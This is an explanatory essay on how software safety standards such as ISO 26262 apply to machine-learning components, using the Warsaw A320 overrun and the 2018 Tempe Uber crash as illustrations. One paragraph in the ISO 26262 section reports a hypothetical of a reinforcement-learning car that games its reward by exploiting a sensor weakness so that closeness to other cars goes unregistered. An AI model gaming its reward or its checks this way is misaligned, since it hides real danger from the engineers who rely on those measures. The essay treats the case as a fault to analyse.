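# Software safety standards and machine learning: which principles are missing and which have been proposed

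## What software safety standards ask for, and the complaint that principles are missing

Software safety standards set out how engineers should develop and check software for safety-critical systems, which are systems whose failure could kill or injure people or do serious damage. The NASA researcher Goodloe gives aircraft, cars and medical devices as examples in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*. Aviation uses DO-178 (now DO-178C), European railways use EN 50128, and carmakers use ISO 26262, while IEC 61508 covers electronic safety equipment across industries.

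Committees wrote these standards for software that programmers write to a specification. A machine-learning component instead gets its behaviour from a model trained on examples, so no programmer writes the rules it follows. Engineers now want to use such components to spot pedestrians, guide aircraft and read medical scans. In 2021 a large survey of the research literature listed a lack of principles for safety among the open challenges in building such systems.

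### Hazards, requirements, levels and safety cases

Safety engineers start from hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to an accident under some external conditions, such as a car's brakes releasing by themselves or an aircraft giving no warning of a stall. Software cannot injure anyone directly, but it can contribute to a hazard through what it controls or monitors.

An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, illustrates the chain from accident to software safety requirement. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) describes a fault called key bounce, in which the pump's software reads one keystroke as several. A nurse enters 10 millilitres an hour and the pump delivers 100. The accident is an overdose, the hazard is a pump running at ten times the intended rate, and the software's contribution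 is the misread key. A software safety requirement to prevent this is that one press of a key shall register as one digit. Between 2005 and 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration received more than 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps, about 1% of which concerned deaths, and it traced some of the problems to software defects.

Engineers have systematic ways of finding such contributions. In fault tree analysis, they start with the hazard and work backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. In a hazard and operability study, a team reviews the design and asks what would happen if a value came out too high, too late or not at all. At this stage they treat the software as a black box, considering only its outputs.

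The standards sort software functions into integrity levels, which determine how rigorous the development and the evidence must be. In the lecture slides *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Kelly counts 28 objectives that a developer must meet at level D of DO-178, 57 at level C, 65 at level B and 66 at level A. Level A has only one more objective than level B but requires a great deal more work. Developers at level A must reach "modified condition/decision coverage", which means their tests show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

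The standards assign levels on different grounds. In DO-178, the level depends mainly on how severe the consequences of a failure would be. In IEC 61508, it depends on how much risk the function has to remove, and in ISO 26262 it also depends on whether a driver could still control the vehicle. The system's design affects the level too. The Boeing 777's primary flight computer has no backup, so it needed the highest level. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one. Because the two fail independently, the software could carry a lower level than the protection system as a whole.

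A safety case brings the evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Kelly distinguishes three kinds of argument within it: that the developers have dealt with the hazards, that the evidence for this deserves confidence, and that the project complies with the relevant standards and laws. Kelly also records criticisms of safety cases. The one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, lacked necessary evidence, and the safety researcher Nancy Leveson has warned of confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to conclude that it is.

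### The five principles

The standards differ in vocabulary, in the techniques they recommend and in how they grade criticality. Hawkins and colleagues, all then at the University of York, nevertheless argued that a small set of principles runs through all of them and holds across industries:

1. Software safety requirements address the software's contribution to the system's hazards.
2. The intent of those requirements survives when engineers break them down into more detailed ones.
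3. The software satisfies its safety requirements.
4. Engineers identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software.
5. Confidence in the other four matches the software's contribution to the system's risk.

Hawkins and colleagues number the last principle "4+1" because it governs how thoroughly a developer must establish each of the other four. Nobody can prove, for example, that a list of safety requirements is complete, so a developer has to decide when the evidence is enough. That decision should depend on how much harm the software could cause.

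The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 illustrates a failure to establish the third principle. A software error probably caused the loss by shutting the descent engines down too early. The test programme had not sufficiently tested the software against the brief false signals that a touchdown sensor can give.

The fourth needs more explanation, because software can satisfy every requirement and still do something dangerous that no requirement mentions. In 2005 a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur produced false warnings and dangerous autopilot movements. The pilot disengaged the autopilot, overrode its commands and returned to Perth. One of the aircraft's accelerometers had failed about four years earlier, and the software had correctly ignored it and used a backup. But after the unit restarted, the software no longer treated the broken accelerometer as faulty, so when the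 backup also failed, it went back to using the broken one. The software met the requirement to ignore faulty sensors, but a design decision about what the unit retained after a restart caused the danger.

The standards cover the principles unevenly. Hawkins and colleagues compare the principles with DO-178C, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 and find that all three standards cover the third principle well. For the second, the standards require traceability, a record linking each detailed requirement to the one above it, but put little weight on whether the detailed requirement preserves the purpose of the higher one. The fourth is covered least well, as none of the three standards explicitly calls for a hazard analysis of the software as its design develops. On the last principle, Kelly notes that there is little evidence that a higher integrity level can be reliably matched to a given reduction in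 risk. People who complain that machine learning lacks principles are therefore comparing it with established practice that had gaps of its own.

### The Warsaw landing

A landing at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 best illustrates the second principle. Air traffic control cleared Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320-200 from Frankfurt, to land in heavy rain. The crew expected a crosswind, so they came in slightly fast and banked the aircraft to the right, which was the proper way to handle one. But the wind had shifted to a tailwind, and the controllers had not told them.

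The A320 had three ways to slow down on the ground: spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wing; thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards; and wheel brakes. Kelly roughly attributes 40% of the deceleration to the spoilers, 40% to the wheel brakes and 20% to the reversers. Deploying spoilers or reversers in the air could be catastrophic, so the designers worked from the sensible requirement that there be no ground deceleration unless the aircraft is on the ground.

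Software has no direct access to the fact of being on the ground. It has sensor readings, and the designers had to express the requirement in terms of those. In Kelly's simplified version the logic ran as follows:

- The aircraft counts as on the ground if each of its two main landing gear legs carries more than 12 tonnes.
- The wheels count as spinning if those on either leg turn faster than 72 knots.
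- The reversers work only if the aircraft counts as on the ground.
- The spoilers and wheel brakes work if the wheels count as spinning, or if the radio altimeter reads less than 10 feet and the aircraft also counts as on the ground.

With the aircraft banked, only one leg took the weight, so the first condition was false and the reversers stayed shut. The tyres skimmed over standing water, so the wheels turned too slowly and the second condition was also false. The altimeter correctly read less than 10 feet, but the designers had joined that reading to the weight test with an "and", so it could not release the spoilers or the brakes by itself. The pilots had no manual override.

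In Kelly's approximate reconstruction, the aircraft touched down at 170 knots, 750 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. Braking began about 12 seconds later, at 1,700 metres, when the aircraft had used nearly half the runway left at touchdown and slowed only to 154 knots. It was still travelling at around 70 knots near the end of the runway, where the pilot saw an earth embankment ahead and steered off to the side. The aircraft ran on for another 90 metres and hit the embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died, including the co-pilot.

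Nothing had broken. As Hawkins and colleagues stress, the software did what its specification required, and the fault lay in translating "on the ground" into 12 tonnes and 72 knots. A test engineer who simulated weight on one leg and slow wheels, and saw the brakes stay off, would have recorded a pass, because such a test is verification, which checks that a component meets its stated requirements. The failure was in validation, which checks that those requirements are right for the real use.

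Hawkins and colleagues argue that engineers cannot, in practice, put every detail into the top-level requirement at the start, because much of the detail depends on design decisions they have not yet made. For example, no one can specify a wheel-speed threshold before someone has decided to use wheel speed. So engineers have to check at each step down whether the new requirement still means what the old one meant. Kelly cautions that it is a matter of judgement whether anyone would have found that combination of wind, bank and water credible beforehand.

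### Principles, techniques, process rules and targets

Warsaw also helps to separate four things that discussions of AI safety standards often run together.

A *principle* states what must be true of the system but not how to achieve it. The five above are principles. For the third, Hawkins and colleagues don't prescribe particular verification techniques, because the right ones depend on the technology and on how critical the software is. A *technique* is a way of producing evidence or removing faults, such as feeding false sensor signals to flight software or proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. A *process rule* governs who does what and when, such as requiring someone other than the programmer to review the code. A *numerical target* sets a quantity to reach. For example, IEC 61508 requires a continuously operating safety function at the second of its four integrity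 levels to average less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

For a camera system that detects pedestrians, one principle is that its developers must find and control the ways it could endanger people. Testing it on images with parts of each person covered is a technique. Having a separate team choose the test images is a process rule, and missing fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000 is a target.

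Each of these can be in place while the others are missing. Even if the developers of the Warsaw logic had tested every condition in it and used independent reviewers, the aircraft would still have run off the runway. Similarly, a system can meet its target and still be unsafe if the 10,000 pedestrians in the count are all upright and in daylight. But a principle without techniques gives developers a duty and no way to show they have met it. Kelly warns against treating compliance with a standard as a "talisman of confidence" and wants evidence specific to the system.

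### How a machine-learning component is made

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) divides the work into four stages: data management, model learning, verification and deployment. For the pedestrian detector, data management means collecting images from cameras on cars, having people mark every pedestrian in them, and setting some of the images aside.

Model learning uses the rest. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which start out more or less random. A training program runs the model on an image and calculates the loss, a score for how far the output is from the marks people made. It then adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the loss. After many passes through the training images, the parameters settle, and the result is a fitted model. Engineers don't choose the individual parameter values, and they usually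 can't say what a given parameter is for.

To verify the fitted model, the developers run it on the images they set aside from fitting. If it misses 100 of the 10,000 pedestrians in those images, its error rate is 1%. More data or a better model may lower the rate, but on a task like this it does not reach zero. Even a test with no errors would show only that errors are rare on images of that kind.

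If a pedestrian were in view of a camera taking ten pictures a second for an hour, a model with a 1% miss rate would miss the person in about 360 of the 36,000 pictures. Most of those misses would do no harm, because the model would detect the person a tenth of a second later. Misses are more dangerous when something about the person, such as a wheelchair or an unusual pose, causes the model to miss them many times in a row. A miss rate averaged over 10,000 pedestrians can be low even if the model repeatedly misses a small group of such people. The average also applies only to surroundings like those in the held-out images, and the model may be deployed in different ones.

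This way of working fits some of the five principles better than others. The first still applies, because engineers derive safety requirements from hazards while they still treat the software as a black box, and they can treat a trained model the same way. The last also still applies, at least as an aim. The difficulties begin with the second, because the training data replace the detailed specification, so there is no chain of increasingly detailed requirements along which an engineer could check that the intent is preserved.

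The third principle needs rewording before it can apply. A trained model will sometimes fail a requirement such as "The software shall detect pedestrians", so a developer has to turn it into a failure rate under stated conditions and argue that the rate is low enough. On the fourth principle, Kelly tells engineers that software never fails at random and will do the wrong thing only if they designed it that way. A fitted model with fixed parameters usually gives the same output for the same image, so its failures are not random either. But nobody designed those failures, and there is no faulty line of code for a reviewer to find.

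### Where the complaint comes from

*Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems*, a 2021 survey by Martínez-Fernández, Bogner and colleagues, made the complaint well known. They sorted 248 studies published between January 2010 and March 2020 by topic and extracted 94 challenges from 39 of them. Two of these challenges concern software safety. One is that no clear principles exist for the quality of safety, and the other is that safety assessments ignore the need to remain valid over the system's lifetime. The complaint arose even though dependability and safety were, by the survey's count, the most studied properties of AI-based systems.

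"Principles for the quality of safety" could mean principles for making a system safe, like those Hawkins and colleagues list, or principles for judging how good a system's safety is. The second kind belongs with quality models, the standard lists of properties engineers use to rate software. Readers more often assume the first meaning, which is also the more alarming.

The survey gives little support for the claim on either reading. Martínez-Fernández and colleagues cite nine papers for their software quality challenges as a group and do not link either safety challenge to a particular paper, so a reader cannot tell who first said that principles were missing, or about which systems. Only one researcher extracted the data from each paper, so a misreading could have passed into the final list.

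One possible source for the claim that principles are missing is a questionnaire that Ishikawa and Yoshioka published in 2019, with answers from 278 people who had worked on machine-learning systems in practice. According to the National Institute of Informatics (2019) in Tokyo, it was a web form, run in June and July 2018 and advertised through mailing lists and social media. About 31% of respondents worked in manufacturing and 23% in software. The sample is a respectable size, but respondents chose themselves, and the questions were about the difficulties of machine-learning engineering in general. The answers can show that engineers found the work hard and felt short of guidance, but not that no principles existed, since a respondent who had never opened a safety standard might give the same answer as one who had searched the standards and found nothing. Another possible source is a 2020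 paper by Jenn and colleagues on the obstacles to certifying machine learning for safety-critical systems. It would better support a claim about safety, because certification was its subject, but its aim was also to identify problems, not to search for proposed principles and report that there were none.

Other work from the same years supports a narrower complaint, that accepted frameworks and methods were missing. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), writing from the car-parts maker DENSO, said in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* that no widely accepted engineering frameworks existed for showing such systems to be safe. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (2021), a systematic review of research from 2015 to 2020, found that no method yet existed for certifying this kind of software. The narrower complaint is easier to defend than the claim that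 principles were missing. A developer in 2020 could have agreed with all five York principles and still had no recognised way to show a regulator that a neural network met the second.

Researchers had also continued to propose principles. *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning* (McCloskey, Allsopp and Carter, 2019) set out a hazard-centred approach built on five principles, and *Towards a Framework for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2019) proposed a framework. Both papers fall within the survey's period. The York group's later paper *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues) argued that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems but that engineers must supplement them, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. Version 1.1 of Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues'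 *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* came out in July 2026, and its writers include two of the three people who proposed the original principles.

So Martínez-Fernández and colleagues probably overstated their case when they claimed that principles were absent. Their survey covers literature only up to March 2020, and its newest study was two years old by the time the University of Stuttgart's *Large secondary study on software engineering for AI-based systems* (2022) announced the survey's journal publication in April 2022.

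The complaint about lifetimes has held up better, though the problem is older than machine learning. The flaw in the Boeing 777's software stayed hidden through four years of service until a second accelerometer failed. None of the five principles covers what happens after release. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 do cover operation and maintenance, and both require developers to reassess the software's effect on safety whenever they change it. But a trained model can become less safe without any such change. Its parameters stay the same after the assessment, but electric scooters may appear on the pavements or a garage may fit a slightly different camera, and the error rate its developers measured then no longer applies.

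## ISO 26262 applied to neural networks

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Most contracts for car electronics explicitly demand compliance with it, according to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) of the University of Waterloo in Canada asked which of the standard's requirements still work when the software is a trained model. They found five areas that need attention: the definition of a hazard, the types of fault, training sets that stand in for specifications, end-to-end learning, and the software techniques the standard requires. Much of their discussion concerns neural networks, models that pass their input through many layers of simple calculations.

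### Hazards, ASILs and the V model

Work under ISO 26262 starts before anyone decides how to build the software. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (ISO, 2018) covers the concept phase, in which engineers define the "item", such as an automatic emergency brake, and list the hazards its malfunctions could create. They then rate each hazard on three scales, which *Automotive safety and machine learning* (Henriksson, Borg and Englund, 2018) describes as severity (how many injuries it could cause), exposure (how often to expect it) and control (how likely someone is to prevent the harm). Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. A hazard that needs no special safety work is labelled QM, for quality management.

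For each hazard, the engineers write a safety goal, which has the same ASIL as the hazard. Every requirement they derive from the goal inherits that level. If "the car shall brake for a pedestrian in its path" is a level D goal, the software requirements derived from it are also level D.

Part 6 of the standard covers the software and arranges the work in a V. On the left side, engineers write the software safety requirements, then design the architecture, then design the individual units, checking each step against the one above it. Programmers write the code at the bottom. On the right side, going up, engineers test the units, then the units working together, then the complete software. These tests show whether the software matches the designs and requirements on the opposite side.

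Part 6 also contains tables of methods, with each method marked for every ASIL. Two plus signs mean the standard highly recommends the method at that level, one means it recommends the method, and a circle means it makes no recommendation for or against. In the table on error handling, for example, graceful degradation (giving up less important functions to protect the vital ones) has one plus sign at levels A and B and two at C and D. Independent parallel redundancy, in which separately built software does the same job side by side, has a circle at A and B, one plus sign at C and two at D.

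These tables assume that careful enough development makes the remaining risk from software acceptable. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) calls this the "safety assurance principle". It governs how rigorously people work but sets no permitted error rate for the software, which is awkward for a component that developers judge mainly by its error rate.

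### What counts as a hazard or a fault

ISO 26262 restricts hazards to harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour". But a driver who has watched a car steer itself well for weeks may stop watching the road, or lose some of the skill needed to take over. If the car then crashes, it may have been working as designed. The standard already requires engineers to address foreseeable misuse, but Salay and colleagues thought this requirement too simple for cases where automation changes how people drive without anyone misusing it. They recommended a broader definition of hazard. ISO 21448, a companion standard, now covers harm without a malfunction.

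Some strange behaviour fits the existing definition. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Salay and colleagues imagine a car that loses reward for driving too close to others and learns to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer register how close it is. This behaviour would be new to most safety engineers, but they could trace it to a fault in the reward function and treat that fault like any other.

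Trained models have types of fault that written code lacks, such as a badly chosen network structure or a flawed training set, and Salay and colleagues wanted the standard to require tools for finding them. They thought the resulting *failures* were the same in kind as those of written code, because such a fault can only make the component give a wrong output for some input, which is also how most programmed software fails. An engineer can therefore ask what happens if the detector reports an empty road when someone is crossing, and the answer doesn't depend on how the detector was built.

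This is correct, but knowing that a failure takes the form of a wrong output is only the first step in controlling it. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2020) cites a catalogue of 1,470 hazards that could affect computer vision algorithms. Engineers still have to find out which of these matter for a given detector and whether its test images cover them.

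### Why nobody can fully specify a pedestrian

Each step down the left side of the V model depends on a complete statement, at the step above, of what the software must do. Spanfelner and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that such a statement may not be possible for perception, and Salay and colleagues later took up the argument.

A requirement that a car identify pedestrians is abstract, but it covers every case, and an engineer can trace it to the hazard of hitting someone. The difficulty arises at the next level of detail, where someone has to specify what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. A complete specification would have to fit every pedestrian and nothing else.

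Salay and Czarnecki tried two partial rules for identifying pedestrians. The first is that an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is almost certainly a pedestrian. This rule misses someone in a wheelchair, someone with one arm and someone whose head is hidden behind another object. The second is that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall. This is true of practically every pedestrian, but also of dogs and litter bins.

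Adding more conditions does not make the rule complete, because the conditions contain words like "leg" and "torso", and nobody has a complete rule for how those look in an image either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. Salay and colleagues also point to psychological research suggesting that rules capture human categories only partly and that people need examples as well.

Developers therefore supply examples instead of written rules. A set of 10,000 labelled images gives the right answer only for those images, while a written rule gives it for every image the rule applies to. The examples may not represent what the car will meet, and the dangerous cases are often rare. Training cannot count as verification either, because the training program fits the model to the same examples. An engineer working down the V therefore reaches a point where there is no complete specification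 to refine further or to verify the finished model against. A pedestrian detector also has no written condition to correct after a failure. The designers of the Airbus at Warsaw had defined "on the ground" by a weight and a wheel speed, so people could see afterwards which condition was at fault.

The problem comes more from the task than from the technology. A programmer who wrote a pedestrian detector by hand would also lack a complete rule for recognizing pedestrians, which is one reason developers train these components instead. Salay and colleagues say only that such functions *may* be impossible to specify. They proposed that the standard require conventional programming where a complete specification is possible and accept an incomplete specification elsewhere, which would still allow trained perception.

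In the second case, developers would write down whatever partial rules they have, specify what the training data must contain and measure how well the data cover the possible situations. Salay and colleagues doubted that more or better data could ever reduce errors enough for high ASILs, so they also wanted the standard to require backups at those levels. One example is a pair of detectors with different models and training sets, where a disagreement would signal a likely error.

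### End-to-end learning

ISO 26262 calls for engineers to divide software into small parts, each with its own job. In a conventional self-driving system, one part finds the lane, another plans a path and another steers. An end-to-end system replaces them with a single model. Salay and colleagues cite a network that Bojarski and colleagues described in 2016, which turned raw sensor data directly into steering commands.

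They object that such a system no longer has units in the standard's sense. A group of values inside the network might seem to detect lanes, but training produced this group, and retraining on slightly different data could rearrange it arbitrarily. An assessor cannot examine the group separately or rely on an earlier assessment of it. The network's layers form a structure, but Salay and colleagues regard it as general-purpose because training supplies the function. In some cases, end-to-end learning also needs exponentially more training data than a system with a programmed architecture. They recommend that the standard allow machine learning only inside individual components.

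This shows that end-to-end systems don't fit the standard, not that they are more dangerous. Salay and colleagues give no accident or test data comparing the two designs, and they concede that a single trained component can become complex enough to raise the same problems. In later proposals, Salay and Czarnecki avoided the question by assuming that engineers use machine learning only for single components, and Radlak and colleagues avoided it by leaving end-to-end driving out of their scheme.

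### The audit of the software techniques

Salay and colleagues counted 75 techniques in Part 6 of the standard's first edition (2011), of which 34 apply to individual units and the rest to the architecture. Because they wanted machine learning confined to units, they reported results for those 34, classifying each as usable as it stands, usable after adaptation, or not applicable.

The results appear as percentages in bar charts, without a count for each class. About 40% of the 34 unit techniques, which would be 13 or 14, did not apply at all. The 2018 follow-up discusses the same methods one by one, and sorting its assessments into the three classes gives roughly the following.

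| Class | Examples | Approximate count, from Salay and Czarnecki |
|---|---|---|
| Usable as it stands | Testing values at the edge of the allowed range; injecting faults | 12 |
| Usable after adaptation | Walking through the design with colleagues; measuring which branches the tests reach | 11 |
| Not applicable | Never using one variable name for two things | 11 |

Most techniques in the first class treat the unit as a black box. Fault injection does not, but it still works on a neural network because engineers can break connections or change parameters at random and observe the effect. Walk-throughs need adapting because reviewers cannot read a neural network the way they read code. The rule about variable names has no equivalent in a trained model.

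The boundaries between the classes are a matter of judgement. Among the 27 techniques that the standard highly recommends at ASIL D, Henriksson and colleagues list seven that the audit found adaptable. One of the seven is the back-to-back test, which compares a design model with the code made from it, but Salay and Czarnecki later judged that this test does not apply. Radlak and colleagues interpret the audit as showing that developers could use or adapt 70% of the highly recommended unit techniques, a higher share than the audit's own charts suggest.

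Even the 40% figure is a poor measure of the damage, because it gives every technique the same weight. Ten of the 11 inapplicable methods in the table are coding rules, such as avoiding recursion and limiting the use of pointers, which help people avoid mistakes and understand programs. A neural network has no pointers, so losing a rule about them matters little. Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard state the intent of such rules, requiring accepted ways of making software clearer but leaving the choice of method open. On the other hand, they found that most of the highly recommended techniques that still apply unchanged belong to the lower ASILs, where less is at stake. Radlak and colleagues point out that the audit did not assess how well the usable techniques catch the new kinds of fault.

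Henriksson and colleagues asked two functional safety experts how to adapt the seven techniques. Both wanted requirements on the training process and the network's design, since an engineer learns little from reading the connections in a finished network. They also cared more about whether a slight change in the input causes a large jump in the output than about whether tests reach every branch. Two interviews, of 48 and 30 minutes, are limited evidence, but they show that experienced safety engineers could see uses for the existing techniques.

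### The 2018 follow-up

Salay and Czarnecki then assessed every requirement in Part 6 for models that learn from marked examples. They counted 83 methods instead of 75, probably because they included eight coding guidelines. They traced most of the difficulty to two obstacles: developers lack a complete specification, and people cannot interpret the finished model. To measure the effect of each, they gave every ASIL *a* a score:

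S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) ÷ Σ R(m, a)

Both sums run over all methods *m* of one type, either testing or verification, which here means reviewing and analysing the software. R is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method at that level and 1 if it recommends it. C is 1 if engineers can still use the method and 0 if they cannot. If a level had only two methods, a highly recommended one that no longer worked and a recommended one that did, the score would be one third. The averages over the four ASILs were:

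| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

When a model cannot be interpreted, the score for testing barely drops, but the score for verification falls by about three quarters. Neural pedestrian detectors usually have both of the problems that Salay and Czarnecki considered, but they did not score a component with both. Such a component could score no higher than the lower figure in each column.

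They proposed 12 new requirements and amended three existing ones. One new requirement is a decision gate, which makes developers use ordinary programming if it can acceptably do the job. Developers could use machine learning to "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", because nobody can specify that task completely. They would have to use ordinary programming to "detect obstacles within 10 metres", since distance sensors and programmed signal processing can handle it. Detecting obstacles is enough if the car only has to avoid hitting things, because every pedestrian is an obstacle, but it is not enough if a collision is unavoidable and the car has to choose what to hit.

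Where developers use machine learning, they would have to write the strongest partial specification they can. It might contain rules like the ones about limbs and height, or *invariants*, which are rules that a certain change to the input should not change the output. If F is the detector and g is a function that adds snow to an image I, the invariant is F(g(I)) = F(I). The invariant applies to every image, including those outside the training set. Developers can use it to create training images, guide training and check the finished model. They would also have to write a specification for the data set that requires better coverage of riskier situations, and choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job.

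Testing raised a harder problem, because Part 6 treats every failed software test as serious, at every ASIL. The standard accepts a very low rate of hardware failure because nobody can prevent all random breakdowns, but programmers can correct every software error they know about. If a detector missed 100 of 10,000 test pedestrians, its developers would have to assess 100 failures, and retraining it to remove some of them might create others. Salay and Czarnecki kept Part 6's rule and added that developers must also establish why the model passed or failed. For example, a detector might pass because the people in the test images usually stood on a pavement.

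To handle the errors that remain, they described ways to add protection around the model. In one, the car relies on the trained detector when its confidence is high and otherwise treats any object under eight feet tall as a pedestrian. This rule would make the car too cautious if it always applied, but it does little harm as an occasional backup. The approach depends on the detector having low confidence when it is wrong, and Salay and Czarnecki warn that one common measure of confidence becomes less reliable for rare inputs.

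They did not try the adapted rules on a real component, and noted that the content of many requirements was still being researched. Radlak and colleagues objected that starting with Part 6 is too late, because machine learning affects the work from the definition of the item onwards. They assigned the extra tasks to documents that ISO 26262 already requires, from the concept phase to monitoring after release, and illustrated this with a lane detector. Carmakers would find this easier to adopt than a new standard, but the lane detector was a simplified example that did not test whether the result would be safe.

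### How much of the difficulty comes from machine learning

The safety researcher Philip Koopman has said that machine learning "breaks the Vee". On this view, rigorous engineering gives people good reason to expect a system to be safe before they test it, and training from data removes that reason. In the position paper *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), Nolte, Salem and colleagues from TU Braunschweig and companies including Mercedes-Benz and Infineon reply that much of the problem comes from the open world in which automated cars drive.

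Some safety problems would affect a self-driving car even if it had no trained components. Developers cannot foresee every situation on a public road, sensors are noisy and have a limited view, and there is no agreed way to turn safety targets for the whole car into pass criteria for its parts. Nolte and colleagues regard a smaller set of problems as specific to AI. Developers have to show that the data and labels are adequate, engineers cannot follow how a network reaches its output, and a slight change in the input can alter the output sharply.

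One proposal is to start with how the car should behave in traffic and leave the choice of technology until later. In its hypothetical example, an automated car passes a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The hazardous behaviour is staying in lane at a speed that leaves too little time to brake. Engineers can identify this behaviour without knowing whether a broken sensor, a poor model or a gap in the specification would cause it. In this example, the cause is that nobody specified that hidden areas exist and may contain people. The engineers turn to the neural network only after finding this gap, and then require its training data to include labelled hidden areas.

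Behaviour analysis helps with two of the problems Salay and colleagues raised. Hazards defined by behaviour need not involve a malfunction, and a rule about slowing down beside parked vehicles does not require anyone to describe a pedestrian. But in the example Nolte and colleagues chose, the specification was at fault. If the specification had mentioned hidden areas and the network had still missed a person in plain view, the analysis would have identified the danger without showing how to verify the network. Nolte and colleagues accept that such risks are specific to AI and that methods for linking a model's measured performance to the safety of the whole car need further research.

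The disagreement with Salay and colleagues is therefore narrower than it appears. Both groups attribute the missing specification partly to the world the car has to perceive, and both keep most of the established engineering methods. The claim that machine learning breaks ISO 26262 is too strong for hazard analysis, failure analysis and black-box testing. It is much closer to the truth for the lower left of the V, where engineers are supposed to verify a detailed design against a complete specification.

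### The next edition

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), from the second edition of ISO 26262, is still in force. ISO confirmed it in 2024 and has marked it for revision. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (January 2024), the safety company UL listed artificial intelligence among the topics the third edition needed to cover and expected publication no earlier than 2027.

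The parts of ISO 26262 are being revised at different speeds. ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which covers supporting processes, on 14 October 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists Part 2, on safety management, at the same stage, but its *Road vehicles* entry for Part 6 shows only a working draft. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), a July summary by the training company Omnex, reports about 300 comments on Part 6 and names the validation of machine learning as a gap the committees still have to address. Omnex expected drafts for ballot in late 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028, but the Part 8 ballot opened a year ahead of that schedule.

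None of this shows that the new edition will adopt the Waterloo proposals. ISO has assigned AI in vehicles to a separate working group and document, ISO/PAS 8800, and DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* records that in June 2026 the group began a report on using that document. The engineering firm HORIBA MIRA asked in 2024 how to keep such fast-moving documents aligned with ISO 26262. The tables of methods in Part 6 could still change before publication. But the Part 8 draft still covers only hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes a system's "nominal performance", meaning how well it does its job when nothing is broken.

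## The 2018 Tempe crash and harm without a malfunction

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car, and the driving system had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The crash therefore falls largely outside ISO 26262, which does not cover harm caused by a system in which nothing has broken.

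### The last six seconds

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The driving system classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal the system assigned to its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.

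The road was dry and the street lights were on. The car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar detected Herzberg about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. The NTSB reconstructed the rest from the recorded data.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
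| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the system changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary. Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, but the system lost the record of her movement with each new label. When a label lasted long enough for the system to predict any movement, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane like other traffic. The system planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

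Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. At that rate the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. In an emergency the system also delayed braking for one second, a pause Uber called "action suppression". This gave the system time to check that the hazard was real and the human operator time to take over. Uber had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The system gave the operator no sound or light signal when the delay began.

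When the second ended, the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe, so the system sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

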